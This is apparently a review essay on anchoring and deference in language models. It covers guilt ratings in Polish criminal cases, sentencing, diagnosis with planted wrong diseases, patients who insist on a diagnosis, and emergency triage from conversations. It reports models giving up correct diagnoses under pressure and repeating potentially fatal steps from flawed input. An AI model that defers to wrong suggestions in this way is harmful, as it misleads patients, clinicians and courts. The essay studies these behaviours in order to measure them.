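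Familiarity with a test may also affect the results. The same researchers gave Jev a famous puzzle about whether a person is more likely to hold a certain job, or to hold that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original and wrong in all 500 responses to a reworded version. The dice experiment is also famous, and it was the only one of their bias tests without a reworded version.

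### Evidence order and a forced early rating

The order of the parts in a case file shouldn't affect a verdict either. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six real Polish criminal cases, simplified and translated into English. Each case opens with the charges, followed in random order by a part that points to guilt and a part that points to innocence. The model rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In some trials it gave a rating only at the end, and in others it also gave one after the first part.

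They ran 720 separate trials on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. For comparison, they used 715 ratings from an earlier study of 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training. The table shows the mean final ratings.

| | Incriminating part first, one rating | Incriminating part first, two ratings | Exonerating part first, one rating | Exonerating part first, two ratings |
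|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

Both people and models gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. With a single rating, the difference was 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. With two ratings, the differences were 1.77, 1.80 and 0.60, respectively. The order effect in the newer model was about a fifth to a third as large as in GPT-4o.

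In the significance tests, the F statistic for order is 425 for GPT-4o, 71 for GPT-5.2 and 54 for people, even though people's ratings moved about three times as far as GPT-5.2's. F compares a shift with the scatter around it, and repeated runs of one model scatter much less than the answers of 120 different people.

By the rules of probability, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in either order, so the effect is an error. Later evidence counted for more, so the error is not anchoring on a first impression, which would have raised ratings when the incriminating part came first. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated jurors in criminal cases, instead reports that early impressions persisted, so the direction of the effect may depend on the format of the trial.

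The early rating looks more like an anchor that the model sets for itself, and it is still in the prompt when the model gives the final rating. The model should give it no weight, because it adds no information to the evidence, which the model can still read. Bessis and colleagues mention anchoring on the model's own earlier output as one possible explanation of their results.

The directions of the shifts are mostly evidence against anchoring. If the early rating were an anchor, one given after only the incriminating part should be high and pull the final rating up, while one given after only the exonerating part should be low and pull it down. In GPT-4o, the early rating raised the final one in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating part came first and by 1.27 when the exonerating part did. Anchoring fits the smaller rise but not the larger one. To lift the final rating from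 4.77 to 6.04, the early rating would have to be above 6, which is hard to believe of a model that had read only the charges and the case for innocence.

In both orders, giving an early rating shifted people's final ratings further toward whatever they had read last, the opposite of anchoring. GPT-5.2's ratings hardly changed when the incriminating part came first and rose by 0.33 when it came last, which is closer to the human pattern. These contrasts are less certain than they look in the table, because a combined analysis found no significant difference between people and the two models in how the early rating's effect depended on the order (p = 0.35).

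Bessis and colleagues suggest replacing the early rating with a neutral question, to see whether merely answering twice raises the final rating. A more direct test of anchoring would change the model's early rating to a 2 or a 9 before the model sees the second part of the evidence. The anchoring index would be the difference between the final ratings in the two cases, divided by 7.

They also tried three other sets of instructions, which told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. The instruction to reason carefully reduced the order effect in GPT-4o by 0.32 points but made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it. That instruction and the legal-expert one also increased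 the effect of the early rating in GPT-5.2, by 0.23 and 0.16 points respectively. No instruction removed the order effect from either model or reliably changed the effect of the early rating in GPT-4o. However, every prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so a model told to reason carefully could not write out its reasoning.

### Comparisons with human judges

Several studies have found models more consistent than judges, or less swayed by sympathy. A model with either quality could still be influenced by a suggested sentence.

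In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent in the file also varied, supporting either upholding the conviction or overturning it. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported that, and in about three quarters of runs when the precedent supported overturning it. The defendant's character made no significant difference.

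The judges responded to the defendant's character but showed no significant response to the precedent, the reverse of GPT-4o's pattern. When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40 percent of the judges did.

GPT-4o's decisions in the original experiment didn't depend on how sympathetic the defendant was, but some other models' decisions did, as did GPT-4o's when it was asked differently. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with models that could read the complete documents, using eight combinations of model and randomness setting. Three combinations showed a sympathy effect, and one showed the reverse, upholding more convictions for the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o showed no effect because it was given summaries of the longest documents. This is doubtful, since the cues were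 in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its answers, again in the reverse direction.

Sympathy also works differently from an anchor. A remorseful defendant gives a judge a reason to be lenient, and a model may have learned from legal texts that this reason doesn't count in an appeal on a point of law. A suggested sentence is a possible answer rather than a reason the model could recognise and set aside, and the war crimes appeal didn't require a numerical answer.

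The appeal did contain one suggested answer, the trial court's conviction. GPT-4o often upheld the conviction contrary to precedent, and Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward affirming. An earlier verdict is an informative anchor because the trial court heard the evidence, so some deference is reasonable. But the trial court convicted in every version, so the experiment can't show how much the verdict influenced the model.

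*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares numerical sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper treats this closeness as a sign of accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

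A model can give consistent answers and still be strongly anchored. Suppose it gives 50 months in every run after a demand of 40 months, and 70 months in every run after a demand of 80. Its anchoring index is then (70 − 50) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5. If the judges' average is 60 months and a typical judge is 15 months away from it, the model is also closer to the average than the typical judge, at 10 months away under both demands. The study also used few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt before the case. If those examples include sentence lengths, changing them would be an easy test of anchoring.

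Agreement with real courts is no better as evidence. The pilot study *Comparing AI and Human judges* found that models' sentences correlated strongly with actual ones and were highly consistent between runs and between models. But the judges had heard a prosecutor's demand before sentencing. If those demands influenced them, a model that predicts their sentences well has partly learned to reproduce that influence.

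### A demand for a sentence or damages

The obvious way to test the main form of legal anchoring in a language model is to give it the same case with a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months and compare the sentences. No published study in English, Chinese, German or Korean seems to have done this, or the equivalent with a plaintiff's claim.

Researchers have changed many other details. Sun, Zappala and colleagues, in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, varied the defendant's race and social status and the number of allegations. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, varied the defendant's gender and family status and the value of the stolen item. Xie, He and colleagues, in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, added social media sentiment to labour disputes. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gives the model a damages figure in a car accident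 case, but keeps it at $750,000 in every version and varies other details, such as where the accident happened and which party deserves sympathy.

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to set compensation in an employment discrimination case and changed only the prestige of the company. ChatGPT 5 Instant's average award rose from $12.5 million against an ordinary company to $24.8 million against a prestigious one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. Prestige may be relevant here, because a prestigious company is probably richer and an award meant to punish might reasonably reflect that.

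The spread of the awards matters more for anchoring. With no explicit anchor in the prompt, Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ChatGPT 5 Thinking's ranged from $8 million to $35 million. If uncertainty makes a model susceptible to anchors, the amount a plaintiff requests should strongly affect awards like these.

Simulated courts include sentencing demands, but nobody has varied them. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, which runs a whole Chinese criminal trial with language models in every role. The prosecution and defence both argue about the sentence before the judge decides. The predicted prison terms were off by 35 percent on average with the full trial and 41 percent without it. Some of that improvement may come from sensible use of the two sides' recommendations, but it could equally come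 from the questioning or the debate, because the researchers removed the whole trial at once.

In *Agents on the Bench* (2024), one judge on a deliberating panel of models revises its sentence to 54 months, citing a colleague's proposal of the same length as one reason. This looks like anchoring, but judges are also meant to consider each other's views when they deliberate. A second run in which the colleague proposed 40 months would be more informative.

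The nearest controlled evidence comes from outside law. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a model graded text with or without information about an earlier evaluation, and that information affected the grades. The researchers tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning on a numerical task, and neither reduced the effect. An earlier score resembles a prosecutor's demand in that both come from someone who has already judged the same material.

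For the same reason, a model that moved toward a prosecutor's demand would be partly right. A prosecutor has read the whole file and usually knows what local courts impose for similar offences, while a model may have only a summary, so a high demand can reflect facts the summary leaves out. But prosecutors argue for one side, so a judge should first subtract any usual excess from the demand, as an appraiser would from an asking price.

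A prosecutor's demand also gives the judge less information when the two share sources of error. In SimCourt, language models play both roles using the same case materials. Outside simulations, prosecutors may also use a model, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that ChatGPT's legal memos favour prosecution by default. A judge's model with the same tendency would then treat the demand as independent support for the same mistake.

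In some courts the demand also has legal force. Lin and Li explain in *Bindingness or Determinacy* that under China's 2018 Criminal Procedure Law, courts should generally adopt the prosecution's recommendation when a defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment. A model with an index near 1 in such a case could simply be applying the law. But Effer-Uhe writes that letting a higher claim for pain and suffering raise the award is contrary to the German legal system, so a model that shifted toward the claim in a German civil case could be making a mistake.

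It is hard to tell from court records how much weight a prosecutor's demand deserves. Kim and Chae study Korean sexual crime cases in *Anchoring Effect of the Prosecutor’s Demand on Sentence*, and in such records serious crimes bring both high demands and long sentences. The final sentence also isn't an independent check on the demand, because the demand may have influenced it.

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the source of the number. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested law students with a design in which both sides make demands and either side can go first. The same design would work on a model almost unchanged, with two additions. Some versions should attribute the same numbers to a throw of dice, since Jhang's tests also attributed numbers to chance. Another version should contain no number, to show how much the model's sentencing varies on its own.

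## Diagnosis when someone has already named a disease

Medical researchers often run the kind of controlled test that is missing for sentencing demands. They give the model two versions of a case with a known diagnosis, one of which adds a disease proposed by a patient or clinician, or taken from an earlier record. The added disease is usually wrong. The researchers compare the model's accuracy on the two versions and count how often it gives the added disease as its answer.

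Diseases don't lie on a numerical scale, so these studies can't calculate an anchoring index and mostly report the drop in accuracy. A clinician's opinion is an informative anchor, so even a model that gives it the right weight will make some errors by following it. If the experimenter supplies only wrong opinions, the drop in accuracy can't show whether the model trusts clinicians too much. To judge that, we also need to know how much its accuracy improves when they are right.

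### Early tests

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam with an added sentence that always names a wrong answer. There are seven such sentences, each meant to imitate a different bias. In one, the patient is convinced of the wrong answer. In another, the model is told that most of its colleagues favour it.

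GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, answered 72.7 percent of the unaltered questions correctly. Adding the sentence about colleagues lowered its accuracy by 14 points, while telling the model that it had previously been confident of the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Accuracy fell more in weaker models, with GPT-3.5 dropping from 49.7 to 23.9 percent when the sentence about colleagues was added.

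The sentences can't fully test the biases they are named after. The one about previous confidence is meant to represent confirmation bias, but the model is given all the evidence and answers with a single letter, so it can't search selectively. Another sentence names the wrong disease as the one doctors most often diagnose in such cases. That is a claim about base rates, and a model that believed it would have good reason to change its answer.

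Schmidgall and colleagues also tried three remedies: a short warning about the bias, an example of a wrong answer caused by it, and that example together with a correct one. The warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the altered questions by 6.1 points. With both examples, GPT-4 averaged 75.2 percent on the altered questions, above its score on the unaltered ones. Solved examples can improve exam answers in general, so this doesn't prove that they removed the bias. A fair comparison would give GPT-4 the same examples with the unaltered questions. Llama 2 70B scored 4.1 points lower with both examples than with no remedy, probably because the prompts became too long for it.

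*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) also tests models of the GPT-4 generation, with one model playing the doctor and another the patient. It introduces each bias by telling one of the two to act it out. GPT-4 diagnosed 52 percent of cases correctly without such an instruction, 50.3 percent when the doctor had a cognitive bias to act out, and 48 percent when the patient did. Mixtral-8x7B fell from 37 to 29 percent with a biased doctor. However, telling a model to play a biased doctor mainly tests how well it plays the part, and GPT-4 openly refused in 25 of 215 dialogues involving gender bias. Its small drops in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that it resists bias.

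Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, gave ChatGPT the materials of five experiments that had misled 265 medical residents in the Netherlands. In one experiment, some cases contained true but distracting details, such as a stomach ulcer in the father of a patient with stomach cancer. When such details came at the start of the case, accuracy fell from 54 to 39 percent for the residents and from 58 to 25 percent for ChatGPT running GPT-4. When they came at the end, accuracy fell less, to 44 percent for the residents and 34 percent for ChatGPT.

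In two of the other experiments, the misleading disease came up before the case, either as the diagnosis of a different patient or in a Wikipedia article. This lowered the residents' accuracy by about 15 points but didn't change ChatGPT's. Those experiments had only eight and four cases, so they could have missed a modest effect. BiasMedQA includes a comparable sentence, saying that the model recently diagnosed the misleading disease in a patient with similar symptoms, and GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67.9 percent with it. The word "similar" may matter because it makes the earlier diagnosis seem relevant.

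### A clinician's list, with and without the right answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested right and wrong input on the same cases. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Varying how much some of the models reasoned before answering gave 21 set-ups. Each one produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a list of next steps, 20 times per case in each of three conditions:

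- The model saw only the case.
- The model also saw an expert clinician's possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and the expert's next steps.
- The model saw the same diagnoses with the correct one deleted, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

The prompt told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The expert's input raised the share of answers that listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and raised it in every set-up. The flawed input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 set-ups. With the flawed input, GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell from 75.5 to 65.1 percent when it answered without reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

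These results don't show that good input is four times as powerful as bad input. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could gain by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues accept that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The flawed list left out the right disease without emphasizing a particular wrong one, so a model lost accuracy only if it dropped a diagnosis it would otherwise have listed.

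The average also combines very different results from individual cases. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of diagnoses that practising clinicians had written for another set of cases. Twenty-five of these lists, covering five cases, lacked the correct diagnosis. In three of the five cases, GPT-4o still included it every time, but in another, the share of answers that included it fell from 90 percent to 2.2 percent.

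Clinicians judged that 246 of the next steps in the flawed input could harm a patient. Of the steps they considered potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1 percent.

### How often the clinician must be right

Suppose a clinician's list contains the correct diagnosis in a share *p* of cases, and the average effects above apply. Showing the list to the model then changes how often the model lists the correct diagnosis by

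20.4 × *p* − 5.4 × (1 − *p*) percentage points.

That is a gain of 15.2 points if the clinician is right in 80 percent of cases and 7.5 points if the clinician is right in 50 percent. The gain falls to zero at 21 percent, so by this measure almost any clinician should share the list.

But a clinician who wants a second opinion gains little from a model that repeats a diagnosis already on the list. A better measure is how often the correct diagnosis appears on at least one of the two lists. The model's answer affects this rate only when the clinician's list lacks the correct diagnosis, and in those cases showing the model the flawed list lowers its success rate by 5.4 points. If *p* is how often the clinician's list contains the correct diagnosis, sharing the list first lowers the combined success rate by 5.4 × (1 − *p*) points, which is 1.1 points when *p* is 80 percent and 2.7 when it is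 50 percent. With GPT-4o, the loss at 50 percent is 14.9 points. Getting the model's list first and comparing the two afterwards is safer, and Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform easily.

This calculation leaves out ranking. The expert's input also moved the correct diagnosis into first place more often, which helps a clinician who has listed it among five others. The calculation assumes that clinicians miss diagnoses in cases of average difficulty, but they probably miss them in harder ones. In those cases, the model may find fewer correct diagnoses on its own, leaving fewer for a wrong suggestion to overturn, but it may also be less confident and so easier to sway.

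### When the clinician argues back

In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues asked the model to choose one final diagnosis from its list. A clinician then argued for the correct disease if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In the main comparison, the clinician supported the argument with points from the case either way.

GPT-4o switched to the named disease every time when that disease was correct and 97 percent of the time when it was wrong. GPT-5 without reasoning switched in 86.4 percent of runs when the named disease was correct and 45.7 percent when it was wrong. At a higher reasoning setting, those rates fell to 26.3 and 6.2 percent.

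Which model is better to work with depends on how often the clinician is right when the clinician and the model disagree. If one of them has the correct diagnosis, and it is the clinician half the time, GPT-5 without reasoning ends up correct in about 70 percent of these disagreements (0.5 × 86.4 + 0.5 × 54.3). The table gives results for other rates.

| Disagreements in which the clinician is right | GPT-4o ends up correct | GPT-5 without reasoning | GPT-5 with reasoning |
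|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 61% | 80% |
| 50% | 52% | 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 81% | 80% | 40% |

GPT-4o is right almost exactly as often as the clinician, so its agreement carries no information. A doctor may still find it reassuring. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite risk, that doctors follow a model's errors. GPT-5 with reasoning does best with a clinician who is usually wrong and worst with one who is usually right. The version without reasoning overtakes it once the clinician is right in about 40 percent of disagreements. A more accurate model will have fewer disagreements in which the clinician is right, though, which is an argument for letting it keep its own diagnosis.

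In 20 of the 21 set-ups, models gave way more often to a plausible wrong disease than to one that fitted the case badly. This is consistent with the expectation that a suggestion has the most influence when the symptoms fit several diseases.

### Patients who diagnose themselves

Patients may also suggest a diagnosis, and they may repeat it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 licensing-exam cases and six older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o-mini also played the patient, who either described the case neutrally or believed one of the exam question's wrong answers and stressed whatever supported it. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose one of four answers.

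Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 72.8 to 65.8 percent, GPT-4o from 82.3 to 73.8, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64 to 25. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly repeating the patient's answer, not guessing, although guessing would also give 25 percent. The patient's answer accounted for 81 percent of its errors, so it adopted that answer in about 61 percent of all consultations.

The wrong answer the patient believed accounted for 46.7 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. That baseline is probably too low, because they picked the most plausible wrong option for the patient to believe, and it would have attracted extra errors anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence. The accuracy of o1-mini, a reasoning model of the same period, fell only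 about 2 points, from 87.2 to 85.1 percent.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models with reasoning modes switched off, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A simulated patient presented one of 1,391 cases, waited for a ranked list of diagnoses, and then insisted on a belief about the diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. When that belief was a wrong answer option from the case's original multiple-choice question, the models ranked it first at the end of 32.1 percent of conversations on average. The rates were 10.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 15.7 percent for Luna.

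Some patients believed they had a disease that the researchers had invented, so no finding in the case could support that diagnosis. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, still made the invented disease its leading diagnosis in half of these conversations. Luna did so in 2.8 percent and Sonnet 5 never did.

Real patients also build a diagnosis into their questions. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' replies to such questions and described the models as vulnerable to diagnostic anchoring. When a question assumed lymphoma, for instance, the model discussed lymphoma without first asking about other symptoms. The reviewers compared the replies with good practice. They had no version of the question that left out lymphoma, so we can't tell how much the word changed the answer.

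### Separating anchoring, deference and confirmation bias

Suppose a breathless patient arrives with a note that mentions asthma, and the model answers "asthma". The model may have anchored on the word, regardless of who wrote it. It may have deferred to a doctor or an insistent patient who believes the diagnosis. Or it may show confirmation bias, asking about wheezing and allergies but not about signs of a blood clot. All three lead to the same answer, so an experiment that plants a disease and records only the final diagnosis can't distinguish between them.

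Neither BiasMedQA nor Zuo's consultations can do so. Zuo's simulated patient names a disease, insists on it and plays down the findings that contradict it, all at once. Zuo and colleagues describe the result as an anchoring effect with pressure toward confirmation, perhaps amplified by the models' tendency to agree.

Researchers can isolate deference by keeping the suggested diagnosis fixed and changing who proposes it. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, did this with 200 dental radiology cases, half of them with images. The neutral prompt named no disease. The misleading prompt added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible wrong diagnosis, without saying who thought so. The authoritative prompt attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. Each prompt was in Turkish and started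 a new chat session.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, no source | Accuracy, specialist | Adopted wrong diagnosis, no source | Adopted wrong diagnosis, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% | 24.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 54.0% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% | 28.0% | 47.5% |
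| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 14.0% | 34.5% |

Across the five models, accuracy fell by 11 points when the diagnosis had no source and by 23.3 when it came from a specialist. Almost half of the larger drop occurred without a named authority. This part looks more like anchoring, though "is thought to be" still suggests that somebody competent holds the view. Geduk and colleagues ran each prompt only once per case, so some changes of answer will be due to chance, but chance wouldn't lower the accuracy of all five models in the same order.

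The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. From the neutral prompt to the one with the specialist's opinion, average confidence fell from 89.6 to 76.7 percent, while accuracy fell from 58.8 to 35.5 percent. With the specialist's opinion, the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The source mattered even more in *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Seven models first diagnosed 1,035 cases. The prompt then attributed the same wrong diagnosis to either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours, and the models reconsidered. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma, switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 30.9 percent of all cases after the clinicians' opinion and in 1.2 percent after the neighbours'. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 11.2 and 1.4 percent. The two prompts also differed in other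 wording, so Fang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini again, changing only the description of the source. The model's final accuracy in this test was 64.9 percent with clinicians and 71.8 percent with neighbours.

The neighbours' suggestions caused fewer errors than the clinicians' did, so the mere mention of a disease can't explain all the errors. Some of the difference reflects reasonable trust, because an experienced clinician's opinion is better evidence than a neighbour's and should move a model further. Changing the source shows how much of the shift depends on the speaker, but it can't separate deference from reasonable trust.

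Fang and colleagues came closer to measuring reasonable trust by using panels of five clinicians who disagreed. As the number supporting the correct diagnosis rose from one to four, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4 to 90 percent. Accuracy rose with each additional supporter, even when the majority diagnosis stayed the same, so the model wasn't simply following the majority. When the prompt included both diseases but not how many clinicians supported each, accuracy was 82.9 percent, compared with 59.4 percent when it included only the wrong one. Including the correct disease helped, perhaps because a model can recognise some diagnoses that it fails to produce unaided.

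The models sometimes changed their diagnosis even when the patient hadn't named a disease. Manoranjan and colleagues included a patient who voiced mild doubt without suggesting an alternative. On average, this doubt changed the leading diagnosis in 65 percent of conversations, a higher rate than for three of the four types of patient who named a disease. For most models, a neutral follow-up question changed the diagnosis far less often. Deference can explain why a model drops a diagnosis when nobody has proposed another, but anchoring can't. Deference probably also accounts for some of the changes after a patient names a disease, with the name helping to determine which diagnosis the model switches to.

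Every model abandoned diagnoses less often when it had rated its confidence 5 out of 5 than when it had rated it lower. Even so, after the patient expressed vague doubt, models abandoned between 26.7 percent (MedGemma-27B) and 93.5 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) of the diagnoses they had rated 5.

When a clinician argued for a wrong disease, GPT-5 was persuaded in 45.7 percent of runs if the clinician gave reasons and 16.5 percent if not, as one would expect of a model that responds to evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. It gave up the correct diagnosis in 42.9 percent of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 73.9 percent when the clinician simply asserted the wrong disease. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, which would be deference, but they didn't test this explanation.

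An experiment that isolated anchoring would have to suggest an irrelevant diagnosis, such as one drawn at random or taken from an unrelated patient's file. The earlier patients in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment come closest to this, and they had no effect on ChatGPT. The large accuracy losses in the other experiments are therefore much better evidence that suggestions sway models than that models anchor in the strict sense.

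Such a test also needs a control text of the same length that names no disease. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added either a repeated finding or irrelevant text to a case. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of comparisons, although neither addition contained anything new. Misleading clinical evidence lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points in the same study, but this differs from a planted opinion because a doctor should also change an estimate when a new finding points to another disease.

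*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends independently varying whether a cue names a disease or is neutral (such as "you are the 47th patient today") and whether participants form their own diagnosis before or after they see the cue. It also recommends recording which tests participants order, because confirmation bias would show up as a preference for tests that could support the suggested disease.

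Lopez and colleagues recorded the models' next steps, but the clinician's input also contained next steps, so a model that proposed the same ones may only have copied them. Giving the model the clinician's diagnoses without the next steps would remove this problem. The test would also need to withhold some findings from the case, so that the model's requests could change what it learned.

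## Diagnosis and triage as information arrives step by step

A model can anchor on a wrong initial diagnosis that nobody suggested. For example, when a patient mentions chest pain, the model might settle on a heart attack and then give too little weight to the history and test results that arrive later. Deference can't explain this error, as it could if a clinician or patient had proposed the diagnosis.

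In such a consultation, the anchor could be the opening information or the answer the model gave after reading it. The opening information is real evidence, so the model is anchored only if it gives that information too much weight. One sign of this would be that the same facts count for less when they come last. The model's earlier answer deserves no weight, like the early guilt ratings in the Polish criminal cases. Several of the experiments send each stage to the model as a new prompt without its previous answers, so they test only the opening information.

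### Triage from a growing conversation

Triage nurses in emergency departments rank patients by urgency. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models do this from written conversations, using the Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, and level 2 is usually for those at high risk of getting worse. Most other patients get level 3, 4 or 5, depending on how many kinds of resources, such as scans or blood tests, they are likely to need.

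The researchers took 425 hospital records, spread almost evenly across the five levels, and used language models to turn each into a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Each model rated a conversation at five checkpoints: after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the remaining turns. The models also rated the 425 complete records.

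The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct levels:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared error of the model's levels ÷ mean squared error after shuffling those levels among the patients)

A perfect rater scores 1, and one whose ratings are unrelated to the patients scores about 0. Because the errors are squared, rating a level 1 patient as level 5 counts 16 times as much as rating that patient as level 2.

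| Model | Complete record | First four turns, generated | Whole conversation, generated | Whole conversation, clinician-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.629 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.580 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.544 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.614 |

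Every model did much worse on the generated conversations than on the records. None did reliably better with the whole conversation than with just the first four turns, and the two Qwen models did reliably worse. These scores are with reasoning off, but turning it on lowered all six scores for whole generated conversations.

The conversations contained the necessary information. Three clinicians read 50 of the generated conversations and chose at each checkpoint whether to assign a triage level or keep reading. They tended to wait for later turns, and they scored between 0.887 and 0.943. Most models given the same choice assigned one after a quarter or half of the remaining turns, and the best, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295. Stopping early probably explains only part of the gap, because no model scored above 0.457 on the full set of 425 conversations even after reading each one to the end.

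### Moving the opening to the end

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint and fail to integrate what follows. Their main evidence comes from deleting parts of the conversations. Removing turns from the middle hardly changed scores, but removing the first four turns lowered scores at the first checkpoint by up to 0.21, and some of the loss persisted at later checkpoints.

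The results for whole conversations fit this conclusion less well. Removing the first four turns lowered the models' scores by only 0.01 to 0.09 points, so they could get most of their score from the rest. The later turns often repeat or imply the complaint, and models asked to infer it from those turns alone usually came close. If the opening and the later turns contain overlapping information, deleting either will have little effect. The small effect of deleting middle turns is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore them.

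Order made even less difference. When the researchers moved the first four turns to the end, no model's score for the whole conversation differed reliably from its score in the normal order. Scores also stayed about the same when the turns were shuffled. Shuffling can put the complaint anywhere, whereas a complaint at the end might benefit from being the most recent thing the model has read, as later evidence did in the Polish cases. If the complaint carries too much weight, the cause is its content, not its position.

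A model should give the complaint some weight, because the triage rules use it, together with the initial vital signs, to identify levels 1 and 2. Comparing kappa scores could miss an order effect that helps some patients and harms others, because two sets of ratings can have the same kappa while disagreeing about individual patients. Comparing each patient's rating in the two orders would show whether this happens.

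### Middle levels, confidence and conversation

All six models gave mostly levels 2 and 3, which alone can keep their kappa low. Suppose a model could identify every patient's correct level but answered only 2 or 3. With equal numbers of patients at each of the five levels, its mean squared error would be lowest if it rated levels 1 and 2 as 2 and the rest as 3. That error would be (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 1.2. Shuffling its ratings randomly among the patients would raise the error to 2.4 on average, so its kappa would be 1 − 1.2 ÷ 2.4 = 0.5. No model scored above 0.5 on the generated conversations at any checkpoint.

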